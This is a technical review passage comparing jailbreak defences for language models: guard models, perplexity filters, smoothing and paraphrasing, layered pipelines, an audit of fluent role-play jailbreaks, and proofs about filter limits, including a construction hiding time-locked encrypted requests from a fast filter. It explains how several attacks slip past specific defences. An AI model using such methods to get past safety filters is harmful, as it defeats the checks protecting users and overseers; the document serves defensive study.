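Luo and Han (2026) considered 19 attacks and 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the largest of these comparisons. They first ran the attacks on six undefended models and chose five attacks to represent the rest. They then measured how much each defence, alone or combined with others of the same kind, lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and dropped the worst, including SmoothLLM and the windowed perplexity filter. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and finally combined the best defences.

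Each attack had a fixed number of tries, from 5 to 80 depending on its type, and a request counted as jailbroken if any try succeeded. This is a severe test because even requests with no attack succeeded on Vicuna about 33% of the time on a single try, and 98% of them succeeded at least once in 80 tries.

Keyword judges made frequent errors in pilot runs, so Luo and Han used a trained classifier from HarmBench instead. The classifier agreed with their own labels on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% of answers from defended ones, in a sample they chose to include difficult cases.

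The table gives success rates on Vicuna, and the last column gives the average reduction across both models. DSN is a suffix search related to GCG. Refusal suppression forbids the model to use typical refusal phrases, and SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of harmless tasks. LLM-Adaptive used a ready-made template and suffix here, despite its name.

| Defence | LLM-Adaptive | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Average reduction |
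|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% | |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% | 19% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% | 80% |
| WildGuard on answers | 24% | 14% | 9% | 65% | 38% | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% | 39% | 67% |
| Safety reminder | 100% | 59% | 82% | 96% | 92% | 18% |
| Three-stage combination | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 97% |

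The perplexity filter averaged 19% because it stopped about 98% of attacks by DSN, a suffix attack, but did nothing useful against the other four methods. A test with more suffix attacks would have given it a much higher average. The trained filters work against a wider range of attacks. WildGuard, an open guard model with seven billion parameters, did better against SequentialBreak when it classified prompts and better against ReNeLLM when it classified answers.

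A safety reminder was the most effective single prompt modification Luo and Han tested, but it reduced attack success by only 18%. They did not test paraphrasing or retokenization, so this result does not show how well those methods work. Apart from SmoothLLM, their prompt modifications leave the attacker's words unchanged and add text, such as reminders, examples of refusals or specially optimised strings.

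### The price of three stages

For security, Luo and Han recommend two guard models that check the prompt, followed by a safety reminder and three more guard models that check the answer. This combination reduced attack success by 97.4%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell by 9.2%. The guard models also added 43 billion parameters to the system and about 2.2 seconds to each response.

Much of that time brings little benefit. The same two checks on the prompt and two checks on the answer, without the reminder, reduced attack success by 94.6% and added 0.48 seconds. Adding GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, raised the reduction to 95.9% and the delay to 2.6 seconds. Two guard models that checked only the prompt reduced attack success by 86.7% with no measurable delay.

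Differences of a few percentage points between these combinations may not be real. The two guard models that check the prompt stopped every LLM-Adaptive attack on Vicuna on their own. With checks on the answer added, 3% of requests got through, although adding a check should never let more attacks through.

Luo and Han then tested their recommendations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 HarmBench requests. The three-stage system stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and reduced attack success by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. SequentialBreak still succeeded on 16.5% of requests to the Gemini model. General answer quality hardly changed, but the system refused about 8% of harmless XSTest questions, none of which the undefended models had refused.

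Two of the attacks rarely worked on GPT-5.4-mini even without a defence, so the defences had little to reduce there. DSN had succeeded on only 2% of requests and refusal suppression on 5%. The researchers left out the most advanced commercial models because pilot attacks on them had almost never succeeded. They chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, so the 97% doesn't measure how well the system would stop prompts designed to get past it.

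### Why layers help when their failures differ

If a first layer misses a share $m_1$ of attacks, the share that gets past both layers is

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Two layers that each miss 20% of attacks together miss 4% if their failures are independent. If they always fail on the same prompts, they still miss 20%.

Both patterns occur in CASCADE with the same two guard models. In single runs of ReNeLLM on Vicuna, the attack succeeded 59.75% of the time without a defence, 13.25% with WildGuard checking the answers, 16% with Llama Guard and 3.75% with both. Llama Guard let through about 27% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence and about 28% of those that WildGuard had missed, so the two guards' failures look nearly independent. The comparison is rough because each run allows several tries. With SequentialBreak, WildGuard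 alone left a success rate of 15.5%, and adding Llama Guard lowered it only to 13.75%. Llama Guard missed almost everything that WildGuard missed, although WildGuard stopped more than half of what Llama Guard missed.

For harmless prompts, by contrast, an operator wants the layers to make the same mistakes. In CASCADE, the pair of checks on the prompt reduced answer quality by 7.0%, the pair on the answer reduced it by 7.4%, and both pairs together reduced it by 7.8%. The combined loss would have been about 14% if the pairs had blocked entirely different harmless requests, so they probably block mostly the same ones.

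Checking the answer as well as the prompt may improve detection only slightly. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on more than ten kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna, it detected 68.3% of attacks from the prompt alone and 73.1% from the prompt and answer together. OpenAI's moderation filter detected 38.3% either way. These results may understate the value of checking answers, because some attacks presumably failed to get a harmful answer, and an output filter is right not to flag a refusal. The small gain is also consistent with one model tending to overlook the same kinds of harm in prompts and answers.

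An output check can also improve the input check over time. GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. If a prompt gets past this comparison but the output check catches the answer, the system adds the prompt to the store. When the store started empty, the system's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of about 90 attack prompts. Chang and colleagues took these prompts from known families of attack, so the result is better evidence of how fast the system learns repeated patterns than of how well it would handle new kinds of attack.

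### Paraphrasing only flagged prompts

A detector can also select the prompts that a mitigation changes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags.

If the filter flags 9% of harmless prompts and each paraphrase lowers quality by 10% to 15%, the average loss across all users is only about 1%. The true loss is probably somewhat higher, because the filter tends to flag code, mathematics and foreign words, which are also hard to paraphrase well. With the slowdown that Xu and colleagues measured on Vicuna, paraphrasing 9% of prompts would add only about 7% to the average time per token.

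For attacks, let $d$ be the share of attack prompts that the filter flags, $a_R$ the success rate of flagged prompts after paraphrasing, and $a_0$ the success rate of unflagged prompts. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}} = d\,a_R + (1-d)\,a_0$$

For ordinary GCG prompts, $d$ is close to 1, so the system is about as safe as one that paraphrases everything. For PAIR, $d$ was 0 in the 2024 comparison, so the gated system would have left the attack's success rate at 88%, whereas paraphrasing every prompt cut it to 26%. Gating therefore removes whatever protection paraphrasing offers against fluent attacks.

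Paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags lets some suffix attacks bypass the paraphraser. When Jain and colleagues optimised 10-token suffixes for low perplexity as well as for jailbreaking, 32% passed the windowed filter and 52% jailbroke the model. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of the suffixes would pass the filter, reach the model unchanged and jailbreak it. Paraphrasing every prompt would probably have removed most of these suffixes.

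### Hardening the prompt and checking the answer

In November 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence that applies the same steps to every request. Their earlier version had missed too many attacks because it relied on a classifier to choose which prompts to protect. The new version places the user's message between markers, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a safety reminder. The same model then rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's prompt, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

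Each defence was run once on 300 fixed HarmBench requests. A second language model then tried to get the same requests answered, with up to ten attempts at each and access to every reply. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions were also counted.

| Model and defence | Fixed requests | Up to ten attempts | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
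| Qwen2.5-7B, markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, markers | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence did best throughout, but the attacker still succeeded against it on nearly half the requests to Qwen. On Llama, its lead over the simple reminder was small enough to be due to chance. The two single defences, markers and the reminder, looked equally good on Llama against fixed requests, but not once the attacker could try again.

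Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts, not from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed beat the layered defence on 41, and one who saw the replies beat it on 48. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 64% of requests. The actual rate was 45%, which suggests that some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others.

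On Qwen, the markers and the reminder together left an attack success rate of 18.3% on the fixed requests, barely better than the markers alone. Adding the output check lowered the rate to 9.7%. The markers and the reminder both work only if the attacker's text doesn't stop the model from obeying an added instruction, and they tended to fail on the same requests. Of the requests on which the adaptive attacker beat the markers, it also beat the reminder on 73%.

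The output check also caused only 16 of the 49 unnecessary refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The rest came from the changes to the prompt. A system with the output check and only one of the prompt changes might therefore be nearly as safe and refuse fewer harmless questions, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination.

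## Six prompt-side defences tested on fluent jailbreaks in 2026

A defence can score well on average in a mixed test by stopping only GCG. In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy published *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit that used only fluent jailbreaks. For each of six defences that read or change the prompt, they stated what must be true of an attack for the defence to work. Before looking at the data, they fixed their predictions of what the results would look like if this assumption was false.

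The tests used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all run on a single workstation with Ollama, a program for running models locally. A model run this way lacks the moderation that companies put around hosted chatbots, so its only protections are its own refusals and any defences its owner adds.

The 100 single-message prompts came mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Many place the request inside a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. They averaged roughly 400 tokens, far longer than a typical GCG prompt. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked some of its labels.

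| Defence | What has to be true of the attack | Predicted result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | It depends on a short suffix that a few changed characters break | Success at or above the undefended rate |
| Erase-and-check | It ends in a removable suffix | The same success rate however much is deleted |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewriting breaks it while keeping the meaning | Success at or above the undefended rate |
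| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and filling them in again removes it | Results follow the model's own refusals, with added noise |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is unusually improbable | Almost no detections at any threshold |
| Conversation monitor | Its turns look more harmful than ordinary ones | Few or late alarms |

The audit has 13,800 records, but 6,000 of them come from a separate test of the conversation monitor, and many others repeat the same 100 prompts at different settings. These are the attack success rates for single messages:

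| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Erase-and-check | Self-denoising | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 11% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 20% | 36% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 43% | 28% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
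| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 11.5% |

No defence came close to stopping the attacks on both Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of failed assumption.

### No separate suffix to disturb

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both depend on the attack being a separate suffix, which a role-play prompt lacks. In the audit, SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters in each of ten copies of the prompt. At that rate, a five-letter word has about a 59% chance of staying intact, and most of the damaged words have only one wrong letter. A model that can understand text with typos can still follow the role-play, so the vote across the copies mostly reproduces the model's response to the original prompt.

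For erase-and-check, the researchers tried deleting up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt (50% is about 198 tokens on average). The attack success rate was 13.2% at all three settings. The safety filter classified every version of a given prompt the same way, as safe in 84% of the records and unsafe in the other 16%. One would expect this if the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt.

However, the audit seems to have used a weaker defence than the published one. Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check to block a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. In 283 of the audit's 1,800 records the filter found every version unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the published rule would have blocked all 91. About 237 records were successful jailbreaks, so the success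 rate would have been

$$\frac{237 - 91}{1800} \approx 8\%$$

The identical rates at the three settings may also be weaker evidence than they look. Models that choose tokens partly at random would rarely produce exactly the same number of jailbreaks three times, so the researchers may have counted the same answers at every setting.

### A harmful meaning that faithful rewriting preserves

Semantic smoothing, like a faithful paraphrase, preserves the meaning that makes a fluent jailbreak work. With smoothing, the jailbreak success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that smoothing protects either model.

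*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-denoised smoothing, which makes several copies of a prompt and hides a random share of the words in each. The same model then fills in the missing words and answers the restored copies. A vote among the answers decides whether to refuse. If more than 60% of the words are hidden, the method deletes the gaps instead, because filling in that many words could change the prompt's meaning.

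The filling-in step repairs the kind of damage SmoothLLM leaves in the text. In the 2024 tests, Vicuna refused 86% of GCG prompts when SmoothLLM changed 5% of the characters, but only 24% when it changed 30%. At 30%, the model often replied that it didn't understand, which did not count as a refusal. With self-denoising, the refusal rate rose from 92% with 5% of the words hidden to 100% with 30% hidden.

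A model is unlikely to guess the missing parts of a gibberish suffix, but it can restore a long role-play much more easily because the remaining 70% of the words give strong clues to the other 30%. Asking the model to produce a fluent text with the same meaning also amounts to asking it to rebuild the jailbreak.

The audit's results fit this explanation only partly. Self-denoising raised Phi-4's attack success rate from 24% to 36% but halved Granite's from 56% to 28%. Pratap and colleagues had predicted that results would follow the model's own refusals with some added noise, but that prediction is vague enough to cover both outcomes. The fall on Granite is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), so hiding and restoring words seems to have removed something that many of those attacks needed. However, 43 of the 600 self-denoising runs ended in errors, and the paper does not break these down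 by model.

Both methods had looked much better against fluent attacks in earlier tests. With self-denoising that hid 30% of the words, Vicuna refused 86% of a set of PAIR prompts, none of which it had refused without a defence. But Ji and colleagues had chosen those prompts because they had already worked on the undefended model. Since some prompts work only some of the time, such a set would do worse on a second try even with no defence. Running PAIR directly against the defended model avoids this problem, and it showed a smaller but still large improvement, with refusals rising from 28% to 68%.

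The audit's semantic smoothing may also have lacked its most useful part, the policy network that chooses the rewrites. In the original tests on Vicuna, PAIR prompts succeeded 44% of the time when Ji and colleagues picked the rewrites at random, and 20% of the time when the network picked them. Pratap and colleagues mention the network when they describe the method, but their listed settings include only the seven rewritten copies.

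### Text that looks normal

The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records spanning five thresholds. The jailbreaks were at least as predictable as ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most harmless text. Pratap and colleagues attribute this failure to the detector's deployment rather than its design, since Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their method missed jailbreaks written by people.

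The audit defines a semantic jailbreak as fluent text with ordinary perplexity and no short passage whose removal would neutralise it. Any prompt that meets this definition will get past a perplexity filter and fall outside the guarantee of erase-and-check, so the result for these two defences was almost certain from the start. The useful finding is that such prompts are easy to collect from public websites and that some still work on models from 2026.

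The conversation monitor also looks for text that stands out, but it faced a different attack, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table above. The attacker spread each request over four polite messages. The monitor scored every turn and raised an alarm when the running total passed a threshold. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those, compared with 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Many of the latter were presumably failed attacks, so 15.1% is not a false positive rate for honest users.

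The researchers chose the monitor's stopping rule themselves because the original paper did not specify one. They also did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so it is impossible to tell whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks.

### Averages that depend on two models

Gemma, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, so a defence could only leave their jailbreak rates unchanged or raise them. Averaging over all six models therefore dilutes the defences' effects on the other two and mixes in stray jailbreaks from these four.

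Phi-4 and Granite give a clearer picture:

| Defence | Average success on Phi-4 and Granite |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% |
| Semantic smoothing | 47.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 31.5% |
| Self-denoising | 32% |
| Perplexity filter | 31.5% |

With erase-and-check, the rate fell by 4 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Granite but rose on Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo, so the defence had no apparent effect on average across all six models.

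Pratap and colleagues also stress that in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, jailbreaks succeeded more often than on the same model without a defence. Seven of the 11 involve models whose undefended success rate was zero, so it could not fall. On Phi-4 and Granite, where the rate could move either way, it rose in four cases and fell in six.

Their finding that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence is better supported. Gemma, OLMo and Qwen with no defence resisted these prompts far better than Phi-4 or Granite did with any of the five. But that ranking isn't a reliable guide to other kinds of attack. Undefended DeepSeek refused every single-message prompt, yet the four-message attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time. OLMo was the only model that did well on both, at 5%.

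### Defences that seem to raise attack success

According to the audit, a defence can make a model less safe. In its main example, attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% when SmoothLLM was used.

Pratap and colleagues suggest this may happen because random characters leave the story readable but disturb the surface features that Phi-4 learned to refuse. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* similarly warns that models may behave unpredictably on damaged text because they never saw it in training. In the retokenization experiments, refusals were also weaker when words reached the model in unfamiliar pieces, and a misplaced character tends to break words up in this way.

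The vote can also raise the attack success rate, because it discards the occasional refusal when most copies of a prompt jailbreak the model. It lowers the rate for prompts whose copies usually fail, so the net effect depends on the mix of prompts.

The evidence for a real rise on Phi-4 is fairly weak, though. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03, which would be modest support for a single planned comparison, but their audit contains 30 comparisons and they did not correct for this.

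The perplexity filter results show how much the rates can change without the defence causing it. A filter can only block prompts, so it cannot cause a jailbreak, yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter in place. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, almost as large a change as the rise under SmoothLLM, even though the perplexity detector never flagged a prompt. Some of that fall may be a real effect, because a separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 of the 3,000 records.

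Some variation is normal when a model chooses its words partly at random. Pratap and colleagues used Ollama's default settings, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives Ollama's documented default temperature as 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 at that temperature. The model refused all of them when each was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, half got an answer that a language-model judge counted as harmful. A score of 0% after one try per prompt therefore does not mean the model will always refuse.

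The judge can add more noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had Llama Guard 3 judge attacks repeatedly. Its verdicts were stable at a temperature of zero, but at higher temperatures it could label the same borderline answer harmful on one call and safe on the next. Repeating an attack with a different random seed usually moved its success rate by up to 20 percentage points. That test used only ten prompts, so each prompt counted for ten points. The audit's 100 prompts should give steadier rates.

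Ordinary sampling noise probably doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek's rate went from 0% to 11% behind erase-and-check, which in its published form can only block, just like the perplexity filter. If the two runs had the same underlying rate and the jailbreaks were independent, all 11 would fall in the same run only about once in a thousand times:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11} \approx 0.001$$

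Something else probably differed between the runs. Perhaps the model answered shortened prompts in the audit's version of the defence. Until someone repeats the undefended and defended runs several times under identical conditions, the rise on Phi-4 is best treated as unconfirmed. One way to test it is to change more characters, which should make Phi-4 comply even more often if Pratap and colleagues' explanation is right.

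### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

The audit used public prompts that nobody had adapted to a particular defence. The failures on Phi-4 and Granite are more serious for this reason, because an attacker could reproduce them by copying text from a website. The zeros are also less reassuring, since developers may have trained newer models to refuse these prompts or similar ones, and a newly written role-play might work better.

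The audit also left out output filters, the natural remedy for prompts that look harmless. It could not have fairly tested one of the best-known filters, Llama Guard 3, because it used that model to decide which answers counted as jailbreaks. As an output filter, the same model would have caught nearly all of them by definition. A fair test would need a different judge, and the choice of judge can greatly change the results. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96% of the time when judged by a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. In many of the apparent successes on Vicuna, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

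*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported rates near zero.

A success rate from a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. A defence that lets copied prompts through has failed against an attacker who made almost no effort, and one that blocks them has been shown to work only against those prompts. Self-denoising may really have halved the success rate on Granite, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can keep rewriting a story until enough of it survives the missing words.

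## What can be proved about detecting and mitigating attacks

Tests can show that a defence fails, but only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and only under the proof's assumptions. SmoothLLM's guarantee, for example, covers suffixes that nobody has found yet, provided that changing a few characters stops them from working. Most theorems about detection and mitigation in general prove limits on what defences can do, and some hold only for a task or model that researchers constructed for the proof.

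### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent problems if running time doesn't matter. Researchers who studied such images had long assumed that detection was easier.

A classifier gives every input a label. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an input $x$ if it gives the correct label to $x$ and to everything within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. A detector is a classifier that may also reject an input, written $\bot$. It is robust if it labels $x$ itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything nearby:

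$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ whenever }\; d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $d$ measures distance. The first condition excludes a detector that simply rejects everything.

Tramèr converts any detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier runs the detector on the input and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

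Suppose the detector withstands changes of up to 8 units. An attacker alters a picture of a cat by 4 units, and the detector rejects the altered picture. The classifier then searches within 4 units of the altered picture. It will find a picture the detector accepts, because the original is in range. Any accepted picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, so the detector must label it "cat".

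Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if anything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label.

Both constructions are impractical because they require searching all the inputs around a picture, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a neural network. Tramèr argues that even an impractical classifier of this kind would be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. A strong claim about a detector therefore deserves as much suspicion as the matching claim about a classifier.

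Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy on small photographs against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

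The theorem transfers poorly to jailbreaks. It could apply to a guard model that labels prompts harmful or harmless, if distance is the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced. A detector that withstands 20 such changes could then be turned into a classifier that withstands 10, but the classifier might have to search $32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$, possible suffixes for a single prompt.

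But the theorem is useful only if nearby inputs share a label, but "How do I make a bomb?" is one word away from "How do I make a bath bomb?" A fluent attack can also change the whole prompt, and any distance large enough to allow that would include almost every prompt of similar length. So the theorem gives a reason to distrust detectors that have been tested only against fixed attacks, but it doesn't limit how well a filter can do against fluent ones.

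### Why the number of valid answers matters

Tramèr compared detection with classification. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) formally defined detection and mitigation and compared the two in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*.

Detection and mitigation can be described as a game with three moves. A trainer learns a model $f$ from examples and gives it to an attacker, but keeps some information private. The attacker then sends an input $x$. The defender replies with a flag $b$, which is 1 if the input looks suspicious, and a defender that mitigates also returns a new answer $y$, which may differ from $f(x)$.

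Both kinds of defence must start from a model that is rarely wrong on ordinary inputs, and must rarely flag such inputs. They differ in what they have to achieve against an attacker with limited resources:

$$\text{detection:}\quad \Pr\big[f(x)\text{ is valid or } b=1\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

$$\text{mitigation:}\quad \Pr\big[y\text{ is valid or } b=1\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. A mitigation may raise the flag too, so this definition is broader than the usual one.

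For classification, where each input has exactly one correct label, a defender can build a detector from a mitigation and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigation, the defender returns $f(x)$ along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigation into a detector, the defender computes the mitigation's answer and raises the flag if it differs from $f(x)$. Suppose an altered stop sign makes $f$ answer "speed limit" while the mitigation still answers "stop". They can't both be right, so the disagreement reveals the attack. On an ordinary picture both are normally right, so they agree and the detector raises no false alarm.

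This comparison fails when an input has many valid answers. Two good models asked for a poem about autumn will write different poems, so a defender who flagged every disagreement would flag nearly every request. The defender would instead have to check whether $f$'s own answer is valid, and a second valid answer doesn't help with that.

Jailbreaks are an awkward case for the distinction between detection and mitigation, because an answer can be worded in endless ways but the model either refuses or complies. If a mitigation refused every harmful request and helped with every harmless one, an operator could run it alongside the unprotected model and flag any request that the model complies with and the mitigation refuses. This would be a good detector however many ways there are to word an answer, and backtranslation already uses a similar comparison. The distinction should matter more when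 an attack makes the model give a bad answer, such as code with a subtle flaw, instead of a forbidden one.

### A task where only mitigation works

To prove that every detector must fail, not just those that use one method of comparison, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task in which questions have levels of difficulty. A valid answer to a question at level $k$ is a question whose level is at least $k + \sqrt{k}$, rounded down. For example, a valid answer to a question at level 100 is a question at level 110 or higher.

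Each training example contains one digital signature, and a question or answer at level $k$ must include a proof that someone has collected $k$ different signatures. Nobody can forge a signature, so the levels a model can reach depend on how much data its trainer had. Because each level is half as common as the one below it, a model can do very well on ordinary questions but be unable to answer hard ones.

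The attacker gives the model an easy question, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats this until the model fails. If the trainer used $K$ examples, this takes roughly $2\sqrt{K}$ rounds, or 200 rounds for 10,000 examples. The attacker needs almost no examples, because the model's answers serve as the harder questions.

In this attack, the attacker encrypts a hard question so that a detector can't see its difficulty level. The encryption doesn't give the attack away, because half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted. The model can still process the question because the task uses a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. A detector can't distinguish the hard question from an easy one, even with far more examples than the trainer had.

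The mitigating defender doesn't need to know the level. After receiving the question, it collects on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ new examples and combines their signatures with those it saved privately during training, to extend the model by about $2\sqrt{K}$ levels. This is enough because an attacker with much less data than the trainer can't get far beyond what the published model produces. The defender answers every question with the extended model and never raises the flag.

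The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including the special encryption and the short proofs about signatures. Under those assumptions, mitigation can succeed where detection is impossible.

The mitigation in the proof answers the original question with a stronger model, whereas a paraphraser changes the question and gives it to the same model. The proof therefore doesn't support paraphrasing as a defence. In this task a faithful paraphrase would leave the level unchanged, and the model would fail as before.

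The proof is closer to using more resources when answering. It also depends on the defender having examples the attacker has not seen. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the trainer could collect these additional examples in advance, provided they stay out of the published model. Jain and colleagues similarly wanted operators to keep their filters' parameters secret.

A later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proves a similar result for computing time instead of examples. After the question arrives, the defender needs roughly the square root of the computation used in training. Here too the defence does a separate calculation instead of building on the published model, so the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot becomes safer by reasoning for longer.

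### A fast filter in front of a slower model

Operators want cheap filters, and Anthropic's production filter adds less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot. Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that attackers can exploit a filter that has much less computing power than its model. For any language model, they construct a modified version and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from ordinary prompts.

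The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s to send messages that nobody could read until they had done a set amount of computation. The solver has to calculate

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to $n$ and can take a shortcut.

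With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, and can therefore replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with 4, its remainder after division by $6 \times 10 = 60$, and compute $2^4 = 16$. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor an $n$ with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer.

In the construction, the attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then hides the encrypted request and the puzzle in the random choices that a text generator makes between plausible words. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks like ordinary generated text. The modified model recovers the hidden data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If solving the puzzle takes 10% of the model's computing time and the filter is allowed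 only 1%, the filter must accept or reject the prompt before it can decrypt the request.

A filter with as much computing time as the model could follow the same steps. But Ball and colleagues also proved that even a more powerful filter fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key secret. Both cases in effect assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

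These results are about models that could exist. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its users' word choices for encrypted messages. A user could ask it to, but would have to put the instructions in the prompt, where a filter could read them. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many real attacks a small filter misses. But it rules out a general proof that a small external filter can protect every model, and it suggests that the risk grows as models become able to compute things their filters can't.

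The theorem also covers only filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from such filters alone and has to involve the model's internals. The theorem doesn't apply to a probe that reads the chatbot's activations, like the one in Anthropic's system, because the chatbot has already done the slow computation.

A paraphraser would probably defeat the basic construction. The hidden request depends on the exact choice of words, so a reworded prompt would no longer decrypt, and the model would answer the innocent text. Paraphrasing defeats GCG suffixes for much the same reason. But Ball and colleagues also found computational barriers for mitigating filters, so defeating one construction does not show that paraphrasing works in general.

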